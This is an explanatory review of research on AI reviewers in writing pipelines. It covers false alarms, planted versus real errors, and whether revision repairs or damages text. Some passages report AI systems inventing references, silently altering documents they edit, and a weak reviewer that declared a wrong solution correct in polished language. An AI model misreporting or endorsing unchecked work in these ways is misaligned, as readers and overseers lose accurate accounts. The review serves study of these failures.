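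Acting on a false alarm can introduce an error. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrongly rejected 16 of 150 correct results, and each time it proposed a wrong value as the correction. At that rate, a writer that copied every correction would make more than 1,000 of the 9,900 correct results wrong while fixing at most 99 wrong ones.

Most tests on full papers don't measure false alarms, but Zubeldia and colleagues checked what reviewers reported on the clean copies. They measured the share of reports that were clearly false, which is closer to one minus precision than to a false-alarm rate. That share was 2.8% for Skepthical in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning, and below 10% for most other systems. Reports about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of these reports were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general criticisms.

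For these low averages, the researchers counted only definite objections, not vague or tentative ones, and didn't count ambiguous cases as false. But users of a public version of OpenAIReview disliked 283 of the 690 comments they voted on. According to a model that sorted the disliked comments by likely reason, 109 described problems that didn't exist, 49 were trivial, and 43 were unreasonable demands for detail. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, so these numbers don't give an error rate for the rest.

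A reviewer can also misstate what the text says. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,267 comments from human and AI reviews of 217 papers, with experts' judgments of whether each comment was correct. Factual errors about the paper appeared in 4.8% of the comments on language-processing papers and 2.5% of those on natural science papers. One reviewer complained that the authors had tested only Gopher, a model without public access, when the paper also reported results with a public model. False claims that something was missing were one of the two main types of error in the language-processing reviews. Asking reviewers to look harder for omissions might therefore produce more of these errors.

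A pipeline could check the reviewer's comments before passing them to the writer, but this is difficult too. Song and colleagues measured how often a checker scores a correct comment higher than an incorrect one. GPT-5.5, reading the whole paper for each comment, did so 63% to 68% of the time, depending on the field, compared with 50% for guessing.

PremiseCheck, their own method, was about as accurate at half the cost. A language model first rewrites the comment as up to six explicit statements, without access to the paper. A cheaper model then estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the lowest estimate becomes the comment's score. For the complaint about Gopher, one statement would be that the paper reports no results with any other model, and the cheaper model can check this directly against the text.

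Song and colleagues also simulated a person reading the three most suspicious comments on each language-processing paper. When PremiseCheck scored all of a review's comments together, these three included a factual error for 40% of the papers with at least one erroneous comment, compared with 29% for GPT-5.5. For the other 60%, the experts had judged all three comments correct.

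## Tests on errors that nobody planted

Detection rates from planted errors apply to real drafts only if the planted errors resemble real ones in how often each type occurs and how hard they are to spot.

The frequency of each type of error matters because reviewers find some types more easily than others. In astrophysics papers, the multi-agent reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built found 80% of the wrong numbers but only 47% of the misrepresented citations. It would find 63% of the errors in a draft with equal numbers of both, but 53% in a draft with four misrepresented citations for every wrong number. Litvak suggests weighting results by how often each type occurs in a random sample of papers, but nobody knows those frequencies.

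Planted errors can also be unnaturally easy to notice. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had people read 50 errors that a language model had written into AI papers. The readers judged that 34% didn't flow from the surrounding sentences, so a reviewer might notice the awkward wording rather than the mistake.

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 224 mathematics exam answers by high-school students and 224 model-written answers to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two or more points on 28.7% of the students' answers but only 12.8% of the model-written ones, possibly because the students' mistakes were more varied. The writer in a pipeline is also a model, so tests on human mistakes may understate how well a reviewer would do in practice.

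Researchers get real errors mainly from newspaper corrections, from papers that the authors later corrected or withdrew, and from experts who check what a model flags. None of these sources gives a complete list of a text's errors. If a published report contains ten errors and readers report only four, a reviewer that finds just those four would score 100% on the published corrections, although its true detection rate is 40%. The score can also be too low, because editors may have removed the easiest errors before publication.

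### Newspaper corrections

*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) sorts 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, published between 2020 and 2023, into 11 types.

| Type of error | Printed | Correct | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Washington State | Oregon State | 57 |
| Whole phrase | imposed sanctions on Deloitte | criticised KPMG | 30 |
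| Number | 30 million yen | 35 million yen | 29 |
| Date | June 2020 | June 2021 | 24 |
| Character with the same sound | a manager's name, misspelt | the right spelling | 23 |
| Related term | sales | operating profit | 18 |
| Order of magnitude | 2 tons | 20,000 tons | 15 |
| Opposite term | youth employment | youth unemployment | 14 |
| Unit or period | per barrel | per gallon | 11 |
| Other word | proposed a budget | expected to propose one | 9 |
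| Grammar | "11th 1st" | November 1st | 4 |

Most of the newspaper's errors were slips over a single word or number. A wrong character, order of magnitude or unit accounted for 21% of its corrections, but for only one of the 620 false answers from language models that the researchers also examined. A reviewer's score on newspaper errors is therefore an imperfect guide to how well it would catch errors in a model's draft.

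To get more test cases, Iwamoto and colleagues created 1,100 artificial errors of seven common types in Nikkei articles, and added 100 cases with no change. They replaced every occurrence of the chosen word or number, so a reviewer couldn't find the error just by comparing two mentions. GPT-5.4 had to mark the wrong words without a search engine or other sources. Its precision $P$ was 78.7% and its detection rate $D$ was 38.8%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

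$$F_1 = \frac{2PD}{P+D} = \frac{2 \times 0.787 \times 0.388}{0.787 + 0.388} \approx 0.52.$$

The researchers also labelled each case by what a reader would need to find the error. GPT-5.4 did best when the surrounding text was enough to reveal the error, as it often was when a word had been swapped for its opposite. It did much worse on errors that required outside knowledge, which made up most of the test. Wrong units and orders of magnitude were easier to catch because they often produce absurd results. For example, a reader can tell without looking it up that the heaviest person ever recorded didn't weigh 635 grams.

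On 147 real errors that a newspaper had corrected, GPT-5.4's F1 was only 16.9%. Changing a word or number would have fixed each one, so they looked much like the artificial errors. Iwamoto and colleagues suggest that real errors depend more on unstated background knowledge. The newspaper's editors had also missed these errors, and may have caught easier ones.

The F1 alone doesn't show whether the model missed most of the errors or raised too many false alarms. A model that finds 10% of the errors with 54% precision has an F1 of about 17%, and so does one that finds 50% of them with 10% precision. Some of the flags counted as false alarms may have pointed to real errors that nobody had reported.

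### Mistakes in published AI papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, had a model look for errors first and then checked its findings. One call to GPT-5 listed objective mistakes in a paper, such as wrong formulas or tables that disagree with the text, and a second call removed those it judged false alarms. The researchers ran this checker on 2,500 papers from the AI conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR.

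The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. Most were minor. But 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers had at least one that the checker rated as potentially substantive, meaning it could change results or mislead readers. The average for NeurIPS rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and it still rose when the checker read only the first ten pages of each paper.

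These are counts of flags, some of which are wrong. Bianchi and colleagues examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They had chosen the 60 at random from papers with at least one potentially substantive flag, so precision may differ for other papers. False alarms typically came from unusual notation or from faulty conversion of the PDF to text, which in one case lost a square-root sign.

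Some of the confirmed mistakes were serious. An invalid step in one proof undermined three of a paper's four main theoretical results. Another paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs instead of about 0.3 million. The checker had no web access, so the right figure must have come from its training.

To estimate the detection rate, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. This allows a rough estimate of the true number of mistakes per paper:

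$$\frac{4.66 \times 0.832}{0.60} \approx 6.5.$$

However, the estimate assumes that the checker finds real mistakes as often as planted ones. If it finds only 30% of the real ones, the average paper contains about 13 mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues say only that their count may be too low.

The number of flags also depends heavily on the model. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes a test in which three open models judged whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost all of them, and the results varied much more between models than between journals. We can learn little about the articles from such counts unless people check the flags.

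Bianchi and colleagues' checker also proposed corrections, as a reviewer in a pipeline might. It suggested 207 fixes for 240 confirmed mistakes, and the researchers judged 157 of them correct and adequate. A writer that applied every suggestion would have repaired 65% of the mistakes.

### Withdrawn and corrected papers

Authors who withdraw a paper often explain what is wrong with it, so researchers can check whether a model finds the same errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark built from withdrawal notices and comments on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published papers. SPOT contains 91 errors from 83 papers, all acknowledged by the papers' authors and identifiable from the paper itself. Most are faulty mathematics, duplicated images or inconsistent data. OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models tested, but it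 found only 21.1% of the errors.

Only 6.1% of o3's reports matched a known error, compared with the 83.2% precision of Bianchi and colleagues' checker. The figure is much lower partly because Son and colleagues counted every report outside the answer key as false, whereas Bianchi and colleagues examined each report. Son and colleagues thought the unmatched reports were highly unlikely to be genuine errors. But if published papers contain as many minor mistakes as Bianchi and colleagues found, some of those reports may well have been right.

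Several later studies used errors of this kind:

- Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested 29 of SPOT's mathematical errors. Their multi-agent reviewer, PAT, divides a paper into segments, allots more computation to the difficult ones, reviews each in depth and combines the reports.
- Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 109 errors that authors had corrected in 100 mathematics papers. They also used 24 errors that mathematicians had found in proofs written by AI systems. Their method rewrites a proof as self-contained steps and checks each one separately.
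- Teo and colleagues tested systems that write general reviews, using withdrawn papers mostly from mathematics and physics. Their own system, MLR, makes three passes over a paper before it produces a review.

| Errors | Reviewer | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| SPOT, all 91 | o3 | 21% |
| SPOT, 29 mathematical errors | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one call | 55% |
| SPOT, 29 mathematical errors | PAT, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% |
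| 109 in mathematics papers | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs pooled | about 60% |
| 24 in AI-written proofs | GPT-5.5, direct check | 54% |
| 24 in AI-written proofs | GPT-5.5, step by step | 66% |
| Withdrawn papers | MLR, with Claude Sonnet 4 | 26% |

Models have clearly improved since o3, though the table overstates the improvement. Jayaram and colleagues left out the image errors, on which o3 had done badly, and their grader was more lenient than the original, accepting any equivalent description of an error. PAT's advantage over a single call may also come from its extra computation. The test measured only detection, but a survey asked authors who had tried an earlier version of PAT on their own drafts about its feedback. Of those who answered, 56% at one conference and 65% at another considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual.

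The AI-written proofs are the closest match to a pipeline, because a model made the errors and experts examined the whole text. About three-quarters of GPT-5.5's reports matched an error that the referees found. But the test had only 16 proofs, and Barkallah and colleagues kept only those that the referees agreed were either essentially flawless or in need of major revision. This excluded borderline proofs, which might be harder to review.

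MLR raised a concern similar to the one in the withdrawal notice for 26% of the withdrawn papers, but identified exactly the same error in only 16%. It did much better on planted errors, finding over 70% of those that contradicted a paper's main claims. Real errors may be harder to find, but MLR may also have done better on the planted ones because they were in AI papers, the field it was designed for. MLR ran on a model from 2025 and read at most ten pages of main text, so some of the faulty proofs may have been on pages it didn't read.

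Withdrawal notices are public, so the answer may be in a model's training data, or the model may find it on the web. Teo and colleagues therefore switched off the agent that searches the literature, but that doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

### Errors that reached publication

Some errors made by AI tools have got through review at journals. In September 2025, PNAS published a commentary about the ageing brain, which it retracted in July 2026. According to *谁的锅？因为虚假引用，他们的文章被知名期刊撤了* (李 and 梅, 2026), the authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn article identifiers into formatted references and hadn't checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases, but the journal's editors had accepted the commentary. A simple program that looked up each identifier would have avoided the problem, so a pipeline may not need a language model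 for this step.

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper with invented references in May 2026. 李 and 梅 report that the author had used generative AI to find and understand sources and had not checked them. The paper had gone through peer review, but the journal found evidence that someone had manipulated the process, so the case doesn't show that independent reviewers missed the errors.

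False statements about the world can be harder to catch than invented references. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in June 2026 after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said that its claims about their use of AI were untrue. KPMG had published the report the year before, according to *A report on the benefits of AI* (Moon, 2026). GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, attributed the disputed claims to AI.

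Individual cases can't show how often review fails, because they don't include the errors that reviewers caught or the ones that nobody has noticed. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a rate for one kind of error, references to works that don't exist. The researchers searched large databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some references had no match even before language models became common, so they attributed only the later increase in unmatched references to AI. They estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to the preprint server arXiv passed moderation, which isn't designed to check reference lists.

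Zhao and colleagues then traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to the versions that journals published. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the invented references, although checking whether a reference exists requires much less expertise than checking a proof. The sample leaves out any preprints that journals rejected, perhaps because a reviewer noticed the references, so journals may catch more than this figure suggests.

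## Experiments on whether review improves the final text

Experimenters test whether review improves a text by comparing the versions from before and after review. An invented reference in a published paper shows that review missed an error, but not whether the paper would have been worse without review.

### Four outcomes

Review fixes a wrong claim only if the reviewer reports the error, the writer acts on the report, and the new version is right. It can also leave the claim unchanged, a fourth outcome besides repair, damage and miscorrection. Suppose a draft says that a bicycle operator's contract ends in March 2026, when it ends in March 2027. The date stays the same if the reviewer misses the error or the writer ignores the reviewer's objection. Changing the date to May 2027 would be a miscorrection.

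*Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026) reports another case where repairs and damage nearly cancelled out. Of 200 answers, 124 were right at first. Full feedback corrected 5 wrong answers but made 3 right ones wrong, leaving 126 right. A version with 80% less feedback corrected one answer and damaged none, leaving 125 right. The shorter feedback may be safer, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

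### One set of answers, three reviewers

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, gave three reviewers the same 100 solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The writer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had attempted each problem once and got 52 right. Each reviewer saw the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer, and either accepted the solution or rejected it with a critique. The writer revised each rejected solution once. All the answers were numbers, so a program could grade them.

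The first reviewer was the same model as the writer. The second was gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized model from another family, and the third was Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model that can solve almost none of these problems.

| | Same model | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | 41 (85%) | 27 (56%) | 2 (4%) |
| – repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| – miscorrected | 23 | 12 | 0 |
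| – unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected (of 52) | 18 (35%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| – damaged | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| – unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Final accuracy (52% without review) | 58% | 64% | 52% |

Self-review had the highest detection rate but led to fewer repairs than review by gpt-oss-20b. The 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b is very unlikely to be chance, while the 6-point gain from self-review could be. The difference between the two gains could also be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that review by gpt-oss-20b leads to better final answers than self-review. It does show that gpt-oss-20b rejected far fewer right answers than self-review did.

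The weakest reviewer changed nothing and doubled token use. It tended to restate the writer's reasoning in polished language and declare it correct. In one case it endorsed a solution that gave 6 when the correct answer was 133.

### Why self-review looked safe

In self-review, the reviewer rejected 18 of the 52 right answers. The damage was limited because the writer ignored 15 of these false alarms, but it changed the other three answers, and all three became wrong. In one of them, the reviewer used an irrelevant theorem to dispute a correct count of 17 circles, and the writer changed the count to 7.

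If the writer had changed all 18 answers with the same result, final accuracy would have been 43%, well below the 52% without review. By the break-even condition, a writer that always followed the review would have needed a reviewer with a precision above 82%, but self-review had a precision of 69%.

Tanveer attributes the low damage to the writer's reluctance to revise, but that can't be the whole explanation. When self-review rejected its answers, the writer changed 32 of the 41 wrong ones but only 3 of the 18 right ones. It may have reworked the problem each time and, if its first answer was right, usually reached it again. This would protect a writer that can check a complaint by recalculating, but not one that has to give a contract's end date without seeing the contract.

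The study also used only one writer, one round of revision and one narrow kind of problem. To stay within a provider's usage limit, Tanveer showed the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so some may have objected to steps they couldn't see. The same limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, which were counted as acceptances, so its true detection rate may be higher than 56%. The writer never revised without a critique, so we don't know how many repairs came simply from having a second try.

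### Self-review or another model family

Earlier research on self-correction had mixed results. Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own output, reported improvements. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* then found that models did not reason better after reconsidering their answers without outside feedback, and often did worse. A later study by Tyen and colleagues attributed such failures to poor detection, since models struggled to find mistakes but could reliably correct them once told where they were. Tanveer's self-reviewer rejected most of the wrong answers, but this led to few repairs. The last two findings may be compatible, because a reviewer can rightly reject a solution while pointing to the wrong step.

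The experiment can't show whether gpt-oss-20b did better because it came from another model family or because it was better at these problems. Llama-3.1-8B also came from another family, and it didn't help. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence from 37 models and nine sets of problems. The models judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families.

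Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. It estimates how much accuracy would rise if a pipeline kept generating answers until the reviewer accepted one. The gain was generally largest when the reviewer and the answering model came from different families, and smallest when a model reviewed its own answers. Reviewers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

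Self-review barely helped the stronger reasoning models, possibly because they already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for two older model families.

In this study, self-reviewers typically erred by accepting wrong answers, whereas Tanveer's self-reviewer rejected too many right ones. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will be too lenient with its own work.

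The best reviewer also depends on what the pipeline does after a rejection. In Tanveer's data, 34 of the 41 answers that self-review accepted were right (83%), compared with 51 of the 72 that gpt-oss-20b accepted (71%). Self-review would therefore have the higher verifier gain, even though it led to fewer repairs. A harsh reviewer may suit a pipeline that can discard a text and start again, while a pipeline that edits the disputed passage needs a reviewer that is usually right.

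### Revisions that end wrong

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) tested how five older models, including gpt-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, revise their answers to mathematics and science questions. Either a model reconsidered its own answer, or three copies of it debated for five rounds. The paper sorted the results into four outcomes: the model kept a right answer, kept a wrong one, corrected a wrong one, or replaced a wrong one with another wrong one.

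Across 14 combinations of model, question set and method, 53% to 94% of revisions ended in a wrong answer. In Tanveer's experiment, the equivalent figures were 74% for self-review and 50% for gpt-oss-20b.

Nilayam and colleagues count any changed answer as a detected error. This misses cases where a model notices a problem but keeps its answer, and includes changes that come from recalculating or writing the same answer differently. Their detection rates therefore aren't comparable with those of a reviewer that gives an explicit verdict.

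The four outcomes also have no separate category for damage, which the researchers group with miscorrection. They put changes to right answers at under 2% of revisions, but their results imply far more. When gpt-4.1 reconsidered its answers to multiple-choice science questions, it made 126 changes, 43 of which ended in a right answer. Those 43 answers must have been wrong before, yet overall accuracy fell by 2 percentage points, or about 12 answers. The model must therefore have damaged roughly 55 right answers (43 + 12), over 40% of all its changes. Unreadable answers could alter this estimate somewhat, but couldn't bring it near 2%.

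The paper also concludes that more agents or rounds can't improve expected accuracy if most revisions end in a wrong answer. But in debates on competition mathematics, 84% of gpt-4.1's revisions ended in a wrong answer and its accuracy still rose from 37% to 45%, perhaps partly because a majority vote combined the three copies' answers. Accuracy can rise even when most revisions end wrong, as long as more revisions correct a wrong answer than spoil a right one.

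### Correct criticism that the writer ignores

*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often correct criticism changes the next answer. The study compared two arrangements on 4,181 olympiad problems, using gpt-oss-120b for every role. In the first, a planner divided up the problem, a solver wrote an answer, and a reviewer sent back advice. In the second, three agents discussed a shared answer and submitted it only when all three approved.

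| | Planner, solver and reviewer | Three-agent discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of criticism | 86% | 64% |
| Correct criticism that changed the next answer | 34% | 94% |
| Repair rate after criticism | 5% | 29% |
| First submitted answer right | 73% | 79% |

The reviewer was right more often than the solver, but the solver usually kept its own answer. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each criticism lowered its accuracy. The solver acted on criticism more often when the reviewer's guidance was put directly into its working context instead of a separate advice field, but it was still right less often than the reviewer.

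Uptake may not explain all of the difference in accuracy, because the two arrangements differ in many other ways, and the discussion used about 1.5 times as many tokens. Still, a developer who tested only the reviewer would have chosen the arrangement that gave worse answers.

### Agents that check their own work

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out computing tasks by typing commands. These agents can test their work. For example, one agent wrote a mathematical proof and ran a program to check it. The program rejected a line, so the agent rewrote that line, and the proof passed the next check.

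Ten models attempted 89 tasks three times each. Three language models read each trace to find when the agent first had a complete solution and classify what its first round of checks found. The researchers then repeated the agent's commands up to that point and ran the official test, which showed whether the solution was right when the agent began checking it.

The agents nearly always checked their work. On average they detected 61.4% of wrong solutions and repaired 49.4% of the ones they detected. The share both detected and repaired is then

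$$0.614 \times 0.494 \approx 0.30.$$

About 70% of the wrong solutions either escaped the first checks or remained wrong after the agent had found a problem.

| Model | First solution right | Errors detected | Detected errors repaired | Detected and repaired | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 16% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 25% | 63% | 36% | 23% | 48% |
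| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 68% | 33% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 41% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 37% | 79% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 49% | 30% | 57% |

The agents improved their work more than one would expect from the 30%. The average share of wrong solutions fell from 68% to 43%, a reduction of about 37%. For GPT-5.5 it fell from 51% to 21%, a reduction of 58%. Luo and colleagues classified only the first round of checks, and the stronger agents evidently fixed many errors that those checks had missed.

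The smallest model detected more of its own errors than GPT-5.5 did but repaired far fewer, perhaps because its errors were more obvious and it was less able to fix them. Across the ten models, repair rates correlated almost perfectly with final accuracy.

Of the errors that agents reported, 93% were real, but only 52% of the solutions that passed their checks were right. A pipeline that publishes whatever its reviewer accepts could also publish errors that the reviewer missed.

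### How far this applies to factual prose

Most of these experiments use tasks with exact answers, so their percentages probably don't apply to prose, although detection and repair are separate steps there too. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped less on questions that depend on factual knowledge than on mathematics and logic. A completed sudoku is easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact from memory requires much the same knowledge as stating it.

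*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting repairs and damage in prose. Its system checks each claim in an answer. It then gives a model the claims that appear false or unverified, with the evidence against the false ones, and the model rewrites the answer.

People examined 30 of the rewritten answers. The original answers contained an average of 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 right ones. The system corrected 67% of the wrong claims but failed to preserve 28% of the right ones, or about 1.6 corrections and 1.2 lost claims per answer. A lost claim may have been left out rather than made wrong.

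The automatic scores look better, with the share of supported claims rising from 62–78% to 84–97%, depending on the model. But the same method both guides the corrections and scores them, and the system keeps a revision only if this score improves, so the results could hardly show harm. Four rival correction methods, which did not share such a safeguard, lowered the score in 12 of 16 tests on history answers that were already about 90% accurate, as expected when a draft has few errors to fix.

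A longer report has more content that a revision can make worse. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* tested five research agents from 2025 on revising their own reports. Some feedback was a request to add a missing point, and some was a request to change the format. The agents made over 90% of the requested changes. But after a request for new content, an average of 31% of the rubric points that a report had already covered got a lower score, compared with 21% after a request about format. Inconsistent grading could account for some of these drops.

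Support for the cited claims also fell in all four agents that provide citations when they were merely asked to reflect on their reports and revise them. Perplexity's agent returned a report with no citations 68% of the time.

When a separate agent made the revisions, the share of spoiled points fell from 30% to 11% for OpenAI's agent, but citation support dropped by 30 percentage points instead of 22. Sending several requests together caused less disruption than sending one. This suggests that a reviewer should send its findings in a single list, although these requests were about missing content, not factual errors.

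*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found different faults in two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they repeatedly edited documents, most of the deterioration came from altered content, and deletions explained only 22% to 27% of it. A pipeline that checks only for missing passages would not catch the alterations.

Agents that write prose may also accept reviewers' findings more readily than the writer in Tanveer's experiment did. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five AI-written research papers that were checked by an internal reviewer. The writer adopted 29 of the reviewer's 40 findings in full and the other 11 in part. Nobody reviewed the final versions, so we don't know how many of these changes fixed a problem.

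Writers may also weaken claims that were sound. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) put paragraphs from research papers through repeated rounds of review and revision. A model judge rated only 5% of the 482 original claims as overstated or contradicted, but writers still weakened or dropped claims, sometimes replacing one with a statement that the evidence didn't establish it. In later rounds, Claude added material, including citations to work published after the paper. Counts of repairs and damage would miss the weakened claims, because a true claim is still true when it becomes vaguer.

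None of these prose experiments had people check every claim in a long report before and after review, so the net effect on factual errors is uncertain. How often writers fix errors probably depends heavily on what the reviewer's report contains. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), where an automatic check supplied the recalculated value after each edit, no writer left a planted error in place.

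## Experiments on what a check has to work with and when it runs

A reviewer agent usually sees the draft and the material the writer worked from. If that material is misleading, the reviewer can approve a false statement even after reading everything carefully. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied this problem in a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses to search its historical archive.

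### Facts that never reach the reviewer

The archive has 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the assistant's search tool fetches at most 20, and its output used to begin with "Found 20 document(s)", so an agent reading it couldn't tell that there were 4,752 more. Jeffries found similar omissions elsewhere in the system. A search within one document was labeled as covering the full text when it had scanned only the first million characters. An early draft of the same search gave an estimated page number without labeling it as an estimate. Documents and page scans were also numbered separately, but the output didn't show which kind of number it was giving, and an agent once cited a document number as a scan number, which pointed to an unrelated item.

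For each of these four problems, Jeffries prepared ten cases, each with two versions of the tool's output, one that left out facts and one that included them. Each case also had a false answer, for instance that the archive contains exactly 20 documents from 1920. Three reviewer models then judged whether the tool's output supported the answer.

When the output left out facts, the reviewers accepted the false answers about search limits, totals and estimates in all 90 verdicts. They rejected the same answers in all 90 verdicts when the output included those facts, so the wording of the output must have caused the change. Clearer labels did little for the numbering problem, reducing acceptance only from 18 of 30 verdicts to 14. Jeffries recommends having a program enforce the difference between the two kinds of number.

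A reviewer that checks only for support may ignore a fact from outside the tool's output. A second experiment therefore varied the question as well as the evidence. Two reviewers judged each of 46 false answers that agents had written, and the table shows how often they accepted these answers.

| Question to the reviewer | Tool output only | With the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
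| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Developers who give a reviewer extra sources should therefore also ask it whether the draft is correct.

Clearer tool output also prevented errors. When Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers themselves, it reduced the share of answers with an unsupported claim from 100% to 8% for search limits, from 62% to 0% for totals and from 100% to 20% for estimates. Some of this improvement may have come from instructions in the clearer output, such as one not to tell the user that a term was absent. Jeffries also chose cases where the system was known to fail and gave the agents no chance to search again, so these rates don't show how often such errors happen in normal use.

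An older experiment found that extra evidence also helps reviewers judge research methods. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash checked research by AI systems for four faults, such as letting test data leak into training. Half of the projects had the fault it was checking for. The model was right 51.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it had only the finished paper. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74.0% of the time, and its false-alarm rate fell from 44% to 30%.

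### A record with gaps

A reviewer can also do worse when given more material. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether reviewers notice when an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. A complete register of replaced documents would show this, but real registers are often incomplete.

The researchers used 48 internet standards that the publisher's index lists as replaced. Each reviewer saw an answer citing the old standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new ones. The researchers had removed any sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement. They counted an error as found only if the reviewer reported that the cited standard had been replaced.

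When the reviewers also received the correct entry from the register, they found 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. A simple program that looks up each standard finds all 48, so the models did no better than the program. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the register, which made those 24 old standards appear still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 errors each reviewer found.

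| Reviewer | Documents only | Documents and faulty register | The same, with a warning that the register is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Lookup program | – | 0 | 0 |

All four models did worse with the faulty register than with no register. They usually approved the answer without comment, although they had the evidence against it. Deleting a different random half produced the same result. Changing the entry from "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, made little difference.

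Warning the reviewers that the register was incomplete restored most of the lost detections for three of the models, but it also brought back their false alarms. The test included 48 correct answers citing standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly reported 8 of them when it had only the documents, none with the faulty register, and 8 again with the warning. It seems to have switched from relying on the register to relying on the documents, without weighing one against the other. A pipeline might work better if a separate program ran the lookup and the model judged from the documents alone, though Shah and colleagues didn't test this.

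Even the results from documents alone may be optimistic. Most of the replacements had nearly the same title as the original, and so did every update that the reviewers mistook for a replacement. The reviewers may have been judging partly by resemblance, which would be less useful for contracts, where an amendment can look nothing like the original. Shah and colleagues also tried their method on superseded clauses in Indian rooftop-solar rules, but they draw no conclusions from that part because people who checked the answer key disagreed with it on 18 of 60 cases.

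### Looking a number up or recalculating it

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that a program catches few numerical errors if it only searches for the numbers in the data. The study compared numbers in 18 papers written by AI research agents with the agents' own files. Of 211 numbers that reported a result, 53 had no proper support. But 47 of those 53 did appear in the files, where they belonged to something else, such as a different experiment. For example, one paper gave 1.57 as a multiplier, but the matching value in the files was a time in seconds. A program that checked only whether a number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

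*PaperAnchor* avoids the search by making the writer supply a recipe for each number. A recipe is a few lines of Python that calculate the number from the raw results, with a one-line description of the calculation. After every edit, a program reruns the recipes and tells the writer which numbers don't match and what the raw results give instead. The check doesn't use a language model.

Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 84.8%, but its recipe returns 81.8421. If $v$ is the printed number, $d$ its number of decimal places and $r$ the recipe's result, the number passes only if

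$$|r - v| \le \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-d}.$$

With one decimal place, the largest permitted difference is 0.05. The printed 84.8 is almost 3 points off and fails, while 81.8 would pass.

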